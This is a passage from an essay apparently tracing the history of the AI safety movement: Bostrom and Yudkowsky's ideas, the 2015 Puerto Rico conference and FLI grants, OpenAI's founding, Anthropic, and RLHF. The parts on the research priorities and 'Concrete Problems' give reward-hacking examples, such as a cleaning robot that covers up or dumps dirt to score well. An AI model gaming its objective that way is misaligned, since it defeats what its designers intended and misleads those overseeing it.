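In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and they want governments to stop anyone from building one. Much of the reasoning is close to Bostrom's, mainly because Bostrom and Yudkowsky had developed it together. Yudkowsky had been worried since the early 2000s and would almost certainly have written a similar book if Bostrom had never written his.

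Bostrom's success may have made it easier for Yudkowsky and Soares to find a publisher and readers for their own book. *Nick Bostrom's book Superintelligence*, a short reference page Yudkowsky wrote with others, calls Bostrom's book the original book-length introduction to alignment theory. The two books differ most in what they recommend. Bostrom told an audience at the Royal Society in 2015 that it would be "tragic" if machine intelligence never reached its full capacity, but he wanted people to solve the control problem first. Yudkowsky and Soares have little hope that anyone will solve it in time.

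The influence of *Superintelligence* is harder to trace in the letter that more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed in July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Their concern, that AI might improve itself faster than people can manage, is a version of Good's intelligence explosion. Bostrom devoted one chapter to how fast such an explosion might happen and part of another to the dangers of racing. But people who work at AI companies can see automated research for themselves, and could have come to worry about losing control of it without his 2014 book.

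If MacAskill is right that most people don't know where the ideas came from, a signatory could owe a great deal to Bostrom without having heard of him, which makes the book's influence here almost impossible to measure. But the same argument could be made for any book that people never mention. The best evidence of influence is that Bostrom's writing scored highly in Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey. Some people like the respondents went to work at AI companies, and they may have made it easier for their colleagues to sign. Those who joined after ChatGPT had plenty of other reasons to sign.

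## The Puerto Rico conference and the first grants programme, 2015

*Superintelligence* impressed several famous people, but most AI researchers still heard about the danger from people who didn't build AI. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) set out to change that. Max Tegmark founded it with Jaan Tallinn, the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre, the statistician Viktoriya Krakovna and the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) dates its creation to May 2014. Eight months later the group, nearly all volunteers, brought leading AI researchers and safety advocates together in Puerto Rico.

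### Three days in San Juan

Tegmark remembers the debate before the conference as "completely dysfunctional". In *The Scouts* (2025), an episode of the podcast *The Last Invention*, he says that people like Yudkowsky and Bostrom were raising the alarm from outside the field, while researchers either ignored the subject or feared that the alarm would hurt their funding. The two groups hardly talked, so each thought the other was crazy or reckless. In his invitation, Tegmark put a picture of a man digging his car out of the snow next to one of the hotel beach and asked people where they would rather be in January.

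Seventy-nine people took part in the conference. Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists an organising committee that included DeepMind's three founders, Stuart Russell, Peter Norvig and Eric Horvitz. Their involvement presumably reassured other researchers that the meeting was serious. Tom Dietterich, the president of the main professional association for AI researchers (AAAI), also attended, as did Ilya Sutskever, one of the two students who had worked with Geoffrey Hinton on the neural network of 2012. The safety advocates included Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Toby Ord and Paul Christiano.

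The organisers admitted no journalists and did not let anyone repeat a speaker's remarks without permission. Sessions covered jobs, the law, when human-level AI might arrive, and whether an intelligence explosion was "science or fiction". Musk and Bostrom spoke in the session on the intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky and Shane Legg sat on its panel. After lunch each day people talked in small groups on the beach. A professor who thought superintelligence was nonsense could still come to discuss who pays when a driverless car crashes, and might meet Yudkowsky over lunch.

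Tallinn paid for the conference. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) spent $2.9 million in 2015, about 5% of it on conferences, mainly this one, according to its *2015 Annual Report* (2016). That 5% is roughly $145,000, or 8% of what the field spent in 2014.

### The letter and the research priorities

The open letter that followed called for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial". Few people could object to that goal, and more than 8,600 had signed the letter by the end of the year, including DeepMind's founders and research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft.

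Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) gave the details in a separate document, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, published in AAAI's magazine. They divide the technical work into four parts. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validity means checking that a system that meets its specification doesn't behave in unwanted ways. Security means keeping attackers out, and control means being able to fix a system that turns out to be wrong. To illustrate validity, they use a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible. It can score well by emptying its dirt onto the floor and cleaning it up again. The robot does exactly what its designers specified, so verification alone would not reveal the mistake.

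Russell and his co-authors then apply the same four headings to machines that outperform people at most cognitive tasks. Much of this part comes from MIRI and Bostrom, including corrigibility and the problem of trusting a successor that reasons by proof. They argue that the chance of building such machines doesn't have to be high to justify some research, just as people insure their homes against fires that probably won't happen. They also recall that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction.

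"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" put MIRI's concerns after several pages on unemployment and driverless cars, which brought them to researchers who would never have read MIRI's papers. But because the agenda was so broad, the signatures on the open letter are weak evidence of concern about superintelligence. Someone who cared only about the short-term problems could sign just as easily.

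### Musk's gift and the 37 grants

Musk announced that he would give FLI $10 million for safety research. In *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, Kumar (2015) quotes him as saying he was giving the money because leading AI researchers had said safety was important. He was already worried about AI, so the conference and letter probably had more effect on when he gave and to whom than on whether he cared about safety.

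About 300 researchers applied for a total of $105 million. In July FLI chose 37 projects. It announced about $7 million in grants, though the individual awards in its annual report add up to $6.7 million. The lower figure is nearly four times what the whole field had spent in 2014. Spread over three years, it came to about $2.2 million a year, which was still more than the field's 2014 spending.

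The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a joint Oxford and Cambridge research centre on AI strategy. Russell got $343,000 to study how machines could learn human values, and MIRI got $250,000 for work led by Benja Fallenstein. Other grants went to projects on autonomous weapons, tax policy in an automated economy and threats to financial markets. Christiano received $50,000. Grace (2015) reports in *New funding for AI Impacts* that her $49,310 grant would help pay a part-time researcher for another year.

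In 2015 universities could probably make good use of about $7 million for AI safety over three years, but not of the $105 million requested in applications. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Musk's contribution to this round was limited to $6 million, and Open Philanthropy added $1.2 million after deciding that good proposals would otherwise miss out. With that addition, FLI could fund every proposal that its panel considered among the strongest. Open Philanthropy also found significantly fewer very strong proposals than FLI had led it to expect.

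Different funding terms might have attracted better proposals. FLI told finalists that they were more likely to succeed if they asked for less than $100,000, and it limited what universities could charge for overheads. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between rounds, and Open Philanthropy suspected that this was partly why deep learning was under-represented. Only one of the 37 project titles mentions a deep network, although neural networks had taken off three years earlier. That project, by Fuxin Li at Georgia Tech, received 1.8% of the money.

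### What the grants produced

The fullest public evaluation is Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), written a year and a half after the projects began. By then FLI had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. If the grantees had spent half the money, each paper cost about $78,000. But the count doesn't measure how good the papers were, or how many the grantees would have written without the grants.

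Open Philanthropy's own judgement of the projects is more useful:

| Number of grants | Open Philanthropy's view in 2017 |
|---|---|
| 4 | Particularly likely to help the field grow |
| 9 | Promising, and unlikely to have happened without this programme |
| 6 | Policy and strategy projects, at least some of which might have happened anyway |
| 8 | Work by effective altruists who would probably have done something similar anyway |
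| 2 | Training in reasoning skills, likely to be valuable |

It gave no assessment of the other eight. If only the first 13 projects were worth the money, the programme paid about $515,000 for each, which is a reasonable but not a low price for a useful project. The same amount would employ a researcher at FHI for more than four years.

Open Philanthropy had low confidence in these ratings because it hadn't studied the projects in depth. It was also judging its own work, and Daniel Dewey, whose opinions the evaluation relies on, had co-written the research priorities and helped FLI run the competition before joining Open Philanthropy. Even so, the evaluation is fairly critical. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had become more worried about researchers who describe their existing work as safety research without changing it.

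Some benefits were less direct. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of American computer science, contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, and he argued for including language like FLI's in one of its calls for proposals. Government funding could easily exceed FLI's grants, but Open Philanthropy wasn't sure that the grants programme had played any part in this.

Nobody seems to have tracked what happened to all 37 recipients, but several became central to the field. Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016. Christiano later started the Alignment Research Center and is now head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Owain Evans, who had a grant to study how machines could infer values from people's imperfect choices, still leads alignment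 research.

Long Ouyang's career is harder to classify. His $99,750 grant was for software that works out what users mean instead of following their words literally. He later joined OpenAI and was first author of its 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions. That work led directly to ChatGPT. Manuela Veloso, whose project was about robots that explain their decisions, left her university post to run AI research at JPMorgan Chase. For many of the professors, the safety grant was one of several, so it would be misleading to say they later left the field.

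The conference may have had its largest effect on a donor. Open Philanthropy sent someone to Puerto Rico, and thought that prominent people who had shown no previous interest in AI safety left taking it more seriously. It made AI risk a priority in March 2015, and by 2017 it was giving the field about $45 million a year. If the conference brought this programme forward by just one month, Open Philanthropy would have given nearly an extra $4 million by the end of 2017, about 25 times what the conference cost. But most of the 2017 money went to OpenAI, so it is much less certain that safety gained in proportion.

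### From Puerto Rico to "Concrete Problems"

Mainstream machine-learning researchers got a safety agenda of their own in June 2016, when Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out five practical research problems. They wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that comes from poor design, and illustrated them with a cleaning robot. Each problem has a close counterpart in the research priorities or in a project that FLI funded:

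| Problem | How the robot might go wrong | Counterpart from 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | It knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster | Daniel Weld's grant on planning without harmful side effects |
| Reward hacking | It covers up a mess instead of cleaning it | The vacuum cleaner that empties out its dirt |
| Scalable supervision | It can't ask its owner about every object it might throw away | Christiano's grant on doing what a human overseer would have done |
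| Safe exploration | It tries putting a wet mop in an electrical socket | Dietterich's grant on acting cautiously when something unexpected happens |
| Distributional shift | It cleans a factory the way it learned to clean an office | Percy Liang's grant on systems that cope with changed conditions |

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had six authors, two of whom, Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had been in Puerto Rico and received grants. The two lead authors, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, had not been there. But Amodei had reviewed FLI's applications for Open Philanthropy and sat on the panel that assessed them, so he had read dozens of proposals on these subjects a year before the paper came out. Open Philanthropy thought this might have increased his interest in AI safety, but it wasn't confident.

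But much of this work was already under way. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) notes that Amodei and his co-authors drew on 170 papers, far more than FLI's grantees could have produced by then. Russell had been writing since 1998 about how a machine might infer from people's behaviour what they want. After his 2009 meeting at Asilomar, Horvitz had helped start a hundred-year study at Stanford whose topics included loss of control. In 1994, Weld and Oren Etzioni, who later criticised Bostrom's warnings, had argued that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone could make them safe.

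Amodei and his colleagues' main contribution was to collect these problems and describe them so that machine-learning researchers could start working on them, without mentioning superintelligence in the summary. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still used their categories eight years later. Without Puerto Rico, somebody would probably have written a similar paper by 2018, because neural networks were improving quickly and often scored well on tasks without doing what their designers intended. The conference and the grants may have brought the paper forward by a year or two.

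Company safety teams grew over the same period. Farquhar roughly estimated that they spent nothing in 2014, $700,000 in 2015 and $1.6 million in 2016, with DeepMind responsible for more than half. Krakovna and János Kramár, who had helped organise the conference, later did safety research at DeepMind. Legg didn't need the conference to persuade him that DeepMind should have a safety team, but it probably helped the team recruit by making safety a less embarrassing subject for researchers to choose.

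The taboo around AI safety lasted longer in universities than Tegmark suggests. He says that much of it "melted away" once researchers saw that safety could mean technical work, but David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay by an academic AI researcher, traces their caution to the "AI winters", when extravagant promises had damaged the field's reputation. It says that academics are still somewhat cautious, but that AI can now do so much that worrying about it takes little speculation. The progress of AI therefore probably did more than the conference to change their minds.

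### Rivals on the beach

The Last Invention's presenter suggests that the people in Puerto Rico agreed to try to avoid a race to build AI, and Tegmark confirms it. But the text he reads out as proof is from the Asilomar principles, which came out of another FLI conference two years later; the 2015 letter had asked only for research. One principle is that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Sam Altman and Amodei, who had both missed Puerto Rico, signed the Asilomar principles.

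Tegmark now thinks competition has compromised nearly all of the principles. People who attended the conference have founded or led five rival AI developers. Musk and Sutskever helped found OpenAI before the end of 2015. Musk later started xAI, Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence, and Mustafa Suleyman left Google and later took charge of AI at Microsoft. Hassabis and Legg were already at DeepMind.

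Blaming the conference for this would be unfair, because AI was becoming valuable enough to attract competitors whether or not the meeting took place. But Tegmark and his colleagues had brought AI developers together when cooperation required almost nothing of them. None of them had to delay a product to sign a letter in 2015 or endorse a principle in 2017. When slowing down became expensive, the signatories had no agreed rules about what counted as cutting corners on safety, and nobody had the power to stop them.

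## The founding of OpenAI, 2015

In the summer of 2015, while FLI was funding safety research with Musk's money, Musk was also planning to build AGI. Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, had suggested it to him in an email on 25 May. By December they had founded OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory, and hired some of the best young researchers in the field.

We know an unusual amount about those months because Musk sued Altman and OpenAI in 2024, and the case made many of the founders' private emails public. It went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the case, so nobody ruled on whether Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had betrayed the charity that Musk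 helped fund. Musk's lawyers said they would appeal.

The emails are better evidence of what the founders wanted in 2015 than anything they said in court. By the time of the court case, Musk had his own AI company and wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to hand over up to $150 billion to OpenAI's charitable foundation. But Altman wrote many of the early emails to win Musk over, and he presumably chose arguments that Musk would like. Altman's published writing from before he wrote them is a useful check on the emails.

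### From a blog post to a laboratory

Early in 2015 Altman wrote two blog posts about the danger of machines more intelligent than people. In the first, reproduced in *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*, he called them "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He wrote that such a machine might wipe us out without hating us, much as we wash bacteria off our hands. It might do so in pursuit of another goal, since most goals could make use of resources that people are using. He called Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the subject.

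In the second post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman asked governments to regulate the technology. He wanted them to watch for groups making progress and to have companies show regulators what their systems could do. Past a certain point, developers might have to work on computers cut off from any network, and a person might have to approve each step by which a program improved itself. He doubted that these safeguards would stop anything except accidents, because people would always be the weak link. He referred readers to the "AI-in-a-box" thought experiments, of the kind Yudkowsky had acted out with Carl Shulman.

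At the end Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts. They included Luke Muehlhauser, who was still running MIRI; Holden Karnofsky, who had refused to recommend the institute three years earlier; and Dario Amodei, whom Altman thanked especially. Before OpenAI existed, Altman was discussing the danger with people from the small group that had spent years arguing about it.

Altman wrote that regulation should ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". By 25 May he had largely given up on slowing down the bad guys. He emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", whose technology would belong to the world through some kind of non-profit. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

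On 24 June Altman sent Musk a fuller plan, and Musk answered, "Agree on all." Seven to ten people would start work in a spare Y Combinator building, with safety as "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology, and five people would decide how to use it for the good of the world whenever that wasn't obvious. Altman suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar (the founder of eBay) and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. Altman also wanted to hold back a letter calling for regulation until the laboratory was under way.

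Musk had agreed to help set up a rival to DeepMind seven weeks before he listened to its plans at the first meeting of its ethics board, on 14 August.

The remaining emails are mostly about money and control. *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), The Verge's list of the trial exhibits, describes an October exchange in which Altman suggested an initial commitment of $100 million and a safety board that would hold a "second key" to anything dangerous. Musk first wanted to settle who would govern the laboratory, because he didn't want to pay for something that went in the wrong direction. In November he argued that it should be an independent charity instead of part of Y Combinator, and suggested calling it "Freemind", as the opposite of DeepMind. Brockman drafted an announcement with a budget of $100 million. Musk thought this would sound hopeless compared with what Google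 and Facebook were spending, so he told them to say $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others didn't give.

They launched OpenAI on 11 December. That morning Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone he had hired, and asked Musk whether he could raise their pay. Ilya Sutskever, who had been at Google, confirmed that he would join about an hour before the announcement.

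### Four motives

Of the motives for founding OpenAI, fear of Google has the strongest support in the documents. Altman's first email names the company, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes evidence that Altman and Musk agreed in 2015 to build AI more safely than Google and Facebook would. Musk's fear was personal and lasted for years. In February 2016 he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and wrote of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

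Musk's account of how the fear led to OpenAI is less reliable. Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* quotes him as saying that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, called him a "speciesist" for caring more about people than about AI. Metz and colleagues place this quarrel at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, after he had accepted Altman's plan. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson dates it to 2013. If Isaacson is right, the quarrel may have made Musk more willing to accept the plan, but Altman still proposed it.

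The fear of Google depended on the ideas of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, so that fear and their influence are not rival explanations. Musk worried that DeepMind would rule the world, not merely that Google would get rich from a very profitable product, and in 2017 Brockman and Sutskever wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". These fears make sense only if the first AGI might give its owner power that nobody could later take away, a possibility that Bostrom had examined at length. In November 2015 Musk said he was getting involved because he believed AI might be the biggest near-term existential threat, and that "action should follow belief".

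Musk could have picked up this fear elsewhere. Hassabis had alarmed him some three years earlier, and Fortune (2026) reports that Musk used *The Terminator* to explain the danger to the jury on his first day in court. The evidence of influence is better for Altman, who in his posts names Bostrom's book, repeats its argument about goals and resources, and refers to Yudkowsky's thought experiment.

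The founders accepted these writers' warning about the danger but not their remedy. Bostrom had warned against racing to build a superintelligence and wanted people to work out how to control one first, but Altman and Musk concluded that they should try to win the race. There was some precedent for this in the early movement. SIAI had spent years planning to build a Friendly AI before somebody careless built an unfriendly one, and Altman's plan was the same idea with much more funding.

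The documents from 2015 show little sign of commercial ambition. OpenAI's articles of incorporation say it exists only for charitable purposes and not for anyone's private gain. Musk expected it to one day earn more than it spent, but he wanted any surplus to go into its reserves. Both men could have made money more easily in other ways.

There is much more evidence of a wish for control, particularly in Musk. By December 2016 he thought that making OpenAI a non-profit might have been a mistake, because it lacked urgency. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever proposed a for-profit company in which he would own 51.2% and they and Altman would each own 11%. They then told him they were afraid that he would keep absolute control of any AGI. In the same message they asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and whether AGI was really his main motivation. Musk stopped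 funding them until they committed to staying, and he left the board in 2018. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he told the jury in 2026 that people trying to make money from AI had to be kept away from it. He later acknowledged that his own company, xAI, is for profit. None of this proves that he was insincere in 2015, because someone who thinks that AGI will decide the future, and that he is the right person to be in charge of it, can want control for reasons that seem to him unselfish.

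The best evidence of the researchers' own motives is their salaries. OpenAI first offered its founding team $175,000 a year and raised this to $275,000 the day after the launch. Brockman noted that Facebook had offered one of them, Wojciech Zaremba, about $1.25 million, though never in writing. Even allowing for the Y Combinator stock that came with the job, people who accepted OpenAI's terms must have wanted something besides money. It might have been the freedom to publish, the mission or the chance to work with Sutskever, but their salaries don't show which. Musk and Altman clearly thought the mission and the openness would help them recruit. While they were drafting the announcement, Musk wrote that its whole purpose was to attract top talent.

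### Was it safer to have many AIs than one?

Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that he and Altman had decided that having many AIs was probably better than having a few. Altman expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence and said it would be available to everyone. When Levy asked whether this would help a villain, Altman replied that most people are good, so their many AIs could together stop the occasional bad one. He said that if a single AI were vastly more powerful than anything else, nothing could stop it from doing harm when it went wrong.

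Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog, Slate Star Codex, many rationalists read, published the best-known objection six days after the launch. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) points out that Musk and Altman kept discussing who would use a superintelligence, as though people would be able to control it. Alexander thought that if a villain ever had real control over the first superintelligence, we should be relieved that anyone could control it.

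He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who wants only to finish first. Dr. Amoral has the advantage because skipping the testing is quicker. People had hoped that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and give him a long lead. But if Dr. Good publishes his work as he goes, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing.

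Alexander then looked for a danger from monopoly that was bad enough to justify this risk. If AI improved slowly and one company dominated it, governments could break the company up, and competitors would probably catch up anyway, as they had with Microsoft. If someone used AI to gain power gradually, the government would step in. A company could gain power before the government acted only if its AI became enormously powerful very quickly, and in that case, he argued, giving everyone the designs would be reckless.

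Alexander's argument is strongest if nobody knows how to control an advanced AI. It is weaker if control turns out to be fairly easy and one company still gets far ahead. He admitted he would prefer constitutional government to rule by Google, but he thought this danger trivial compared with extinction. Someone who considered a permanent dictatorship nearly as bad as extinction, as OpenAI's founders seem to have, could reasonably disagree.

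Whether the founders or Alexander are right depends on how likely each developer is to cause a catastrophe by accident. Suppose a lone developer has a 30% chance of using AGI to seize power, and that having five developers cuts this to 5%. If each developer also has an independent 5% chance of causing an accidental catastrophe, the total risk is 33.5% with one developer and 26.5% with five, so the founders are right. If the chance of an accident is 10% per developer, the total risk is 37% with one and 44% with five, so Alexander is right. This calculation favors the founders by assuming that competition doesn't make anyone more careless. However, it also assumes that the other AIs could never contain an accident, as Altman hoped they would, and this favors Alexander.

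Hassabis sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay on 2 January 2016 and told him that publishing everything was "actually very dangerous". Hassabis was not impartial, since Musk had founded OpenAI to compete with him. Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues, and Sutskever replied within the hour. Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that "open" meant everyone should benefit from the results, even if OpenAI kept the science to itself. He thought sharing everything was still right for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment, and Musk answered "Yup" to the email.

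About three weeks after the launch, the founders privately accepted much of Alexander's case against openness. They didn't hide this for long, as Brockman was soon preparing to tell *Wired* that OpenAI might hold back dangerous technology. But the concession weakened their answer to Levy. If OpenAI kept its most powerful systems to itself, people wouldn't each have an AI to protect them from bad ones, and OpenAI would just be one more company trying to build AGI.

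Alexander's fear about publication mostly didn't come true at OpenAI, which in 2020 gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3, its most powerful language model at the time. His fear about competition proved more accurate. People in the field had told him that competition was increasing, and he saw OpenAI as a desperate act by someone who no longer expected the developers to cooperate.

### Altman's compliment and Yudkowsky's verdict

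On 3 February 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding and was "critical in the decision to start openai" (reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023).

Altman had a reason to exaggerate, since Yudkowsky was among his harshest critics and would hate the compliment. He gave Musk similar credit in a text message that same month, saying he didn't think OpenAI would have happened without Musk (trial documents quoted in Fortune, 2026). Both statements can be true, because a company may need both an idea and a donor. But Altman sent the text while asking Musk to stop attacking OpenAI in public, so he had a reason to flatter him.

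Altman's writing from 2015 is more trustworthy, and it suggests that Bostrom influenced him more directly than Yudkowsky did. Altman recommended Bostrom's book by name but mentioned only one of Yudkowsky's ideas, without naming Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky still deserves some indirect credit, because he had helped Bostrom develop the argument and had founded the institute whose director read Altman's drafts.

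Yudkowsky does not want credit for the founding of OpenAI. He has written that its launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival", and that nothing else its founders did in their lives mattered by comparison. In his view, AI developers had been starting to cooperate, and Musk turned their attention to who would get the technology first. Some effective altruists have pointed out that if Yudkowsky is right about OpenAI, and if warnings about AI helped to bring it about, the harm done by those warnings might outweigh all the good the movement has done.

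He probably overestimates how much cooperation there was to destroy. The developers at Puerto Rico had agreed only that more research would be a good idea, and large technology companies had been bidding against one another for AI researchers since 2012. Still, any later agreement became harder to reach once there was a new laboratory whose founders had told each other that DeepMind must not win. Hassabis had particular reason to distrust them because he had just shown Musk his plans.

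### OpenAI without the early writing

The researchers would certainly have worked on AI without OpenAI. Sutskever was already at Google, and DeepMind and Facebook were bidding for several of the others. Most of them would have spent the next few years at those companies, doing similar work for more pay. The early writing therefore did little to increase the number of people building AI in 2015, but it helped bring a talented group together outside Google.

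Altman would probably have become involved in AI too. He had studied in Stanford's AI laboratory, and in his 2015 posts he wrote that neural networks had done better than he expected at describing photographs and playing video games. But if he had seen AI only as an opportunity, he would most naturally have invested in AI start-ups, since he ran Y Combinator. He would have had no need to give the technology to a foundation and no reason to hurry to get ahead of Google.

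Money was the hardest part to replace. In October 2015 Altman told Musk that Gates hadn't yet committed and that Mark Zuckerberg probably wouldn't, because he had his own AI laboratory. OpenAI never received the $1 billion it had announced. By February 2016 the plan was for Musk to give $20 million a year for three years, Altman $10 million and others $5 million, about a tenth of that sum in total. Musk gave $15.4 million in 2016, more than twice Farquhar's estimate of what the whole AI safety field spent that year. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported by Fortune (2024), it received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else during its years as a charity.

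At the trial, Musk's donations were put at $38 million. Together with Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant in 2017, this means that donors who feared AI supplied about half of what OpenAI raised as a charity. Ordinary investors could have replaced them only if OpenAI had been a company with a product to sell and shares to offer.

Without the early writing, it seems unlikely that anyone would have founded a non-profit in 2015 to stop Google from controlling AGI. It is much more likely that DeepMind would still have had an independent rival by about 2018, because neural networks were improving quickly, investors were becoming interested, and not all ambitious researchers wanted to work for Google. That rival would probably have been a business from the beginning, and it might have had no safety team, whereas OpenAI set one up in its first full year. The safety team may have been more valuable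 than OpenAI's charitable structure, which did little to restrain the organization later.

This influence cost the movement almost nothing. If *Superintelligence* deserves credit for just a tenth of what Musk gave to OpenAI, that is $3.8 million, about three times what the book cost to produce. But Bostrom was not trying to raise money for a new AGI company, and a donor who paid for the book in 2012 to make AI safer might well have regretted the result.

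### Anthropic

At the end of 2020 Dario Amodei left OpenAI, where he had led the research behind GPT-3. Several colleagues went with him, including his sister Daniela and Chris Olah, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic, which also develops advanced AI. Amodei has said the group believed that language models would keep improving as they got bigger, and that making them bigger wouldn't be enough to make them safe. OpenAI was also becoming more dependent on Microsoft. In October 2020 Altman told Musk that OpenAI could not compete with DeepMind without many billions of dollars, and that Microsoft still seemed the best way to get them with the least compromise.

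The early movement contributed more to Anthropic than to OpenAI. Amodei had commented on Karnofsky's critique of SIAI in 2012, assessed FLI's grant applications in 2015 and reviewed MIRI's mathematics in 2016. Jaan Tallinn, whom Yudkowsky had persuaded in an airport restaurant, led Anthropic's first investment round of $124 million, about seventy times what the whole field spent in 2014. Moskovitz also invested. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei. In 2017, according to an email to Musk from his adviser Shivon Zilis, Karnofsky was annoyed by OpenAI's plans to become a for-profit company and may have offered it more money to remain a charity. Anthropic has been a for-profit company from the start, but it has a legal duty to consider the public benefit.

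Without the early writing, some of these people might still have left OpenAI to start a competitor, since GPT-3 had shown how valuable their skills were. But they would have had less reason to organise it around safety, and would have needed another lead investor. Anthropic depended on the movement, but also on what its founders had learned at OpenAI about training large models.

The argument for starting Anthropic resembled the one Altman had made to Musk in May 2015, that someone was going to build very powerful AI, so it was better for careful people to be among those who did. This time, OpenAI was one of the companies Anthropic's founders hoped to improve on. Their leaving may have gained little if they would otherwise have stayed and made OpenAI safer. But if OpenAI's leaders had stopped listening to them, the founders could probably do more from outside, by showing that a company could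 take more care and still compete. To show that, they had to build models as powerful as OpenAI's, which gave OpenAI another rival to keep ahead of.

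## Whether the early movement sped up AI

The three companies with the leading public models in late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all have links to people who feared AI. Yudkowsky helped DeepMind's founders reach their first big investor, OpenAI began partly as an attempt to build AGI more safely than Google would, and Anthropic drew its founders and early money largely from the safety movement. Critics conclude that a movement meant to prevent a catastrophe has brought it closer. If they are right, early donations did have a great deal of influence for very little money, but that influence was harmful and donors would have done better not to give.

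In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo makes the fullest case that the early movement sped up AI. The founding of the companies is only a small part of his case. The movement's stated plan was to advance alignment faster than capabilities, so that people would know how to control powerful AI by the time it existed. Ngo argues that alignment researchers instead did much of the work that made AI systems more capable and profitable after 2015, and justified it as safety research. He worked at DeepMind from 2018 and at OpenAI from 2021, so he saw some of this himself, and he admits that he went along with it. He once downvoted a post about the movement's silence on AI companies because he feared alienating OpenAI.

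Ngo argues that nobody should trust people with great power if they tend to bring about the opposite of what they intend. His argument is reasonable whether or not speeding up AI was bad for the world, which he thinks he can't judge reliably. But anyone asking whether early donations were a bargain also needs to know how large the acceleration was and what benefits it brought.

### Human feedback, GPT and ChatGPT

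Ngo's first example is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which trains AI on people's judgements. People compare two answers from a model and pick the better one, and a second network learns to predict their choices. Developers then adjust the model so that its answers get higher scores from the second network. The method is useful when a good answer is easier to recognise than to define. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017, first with agents learning simple behaviour in toy environments and later with language models.

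Christiano wanted to use human feedback as a first step. He expected it to fail once AI systems did things that people couldn't evaluate, and he hoped to fix that with more ambitious methods in which AI systems would help people judge the work. But the first step also made language models much easier to sell. Without such training, a model continues whatever text it is given, so it may answer a question with a list of similar questions. Training on human feedback makes it do what its user wants more often, which is also a modest improvement in alignment.

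The second case is the growth of OpenAI's GPT models, which learn by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever were mainly responsible for the first one. According to Ngo, Dario Amodei then pushed for much larger versions, arguing partly that alignment research needed a model good enough to discuss human values with. Amodei led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 graphics chips. It came out in 2020 and was more than 100 times the size of GPT-2. As Ngo understands it, Christiano opposed this strategy inside OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher there, supported it.

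Amodei's team also published a paper on "scaling laws", showing how predictably language models improve with more computing power and data. Ngo believes the paper did a lot to persuade academics that AGI was plausible. He criticised Amodei for being unwilling to hold it back, but retracted the criticism after readers told him that OpenAI had delayed the paper for about six months.

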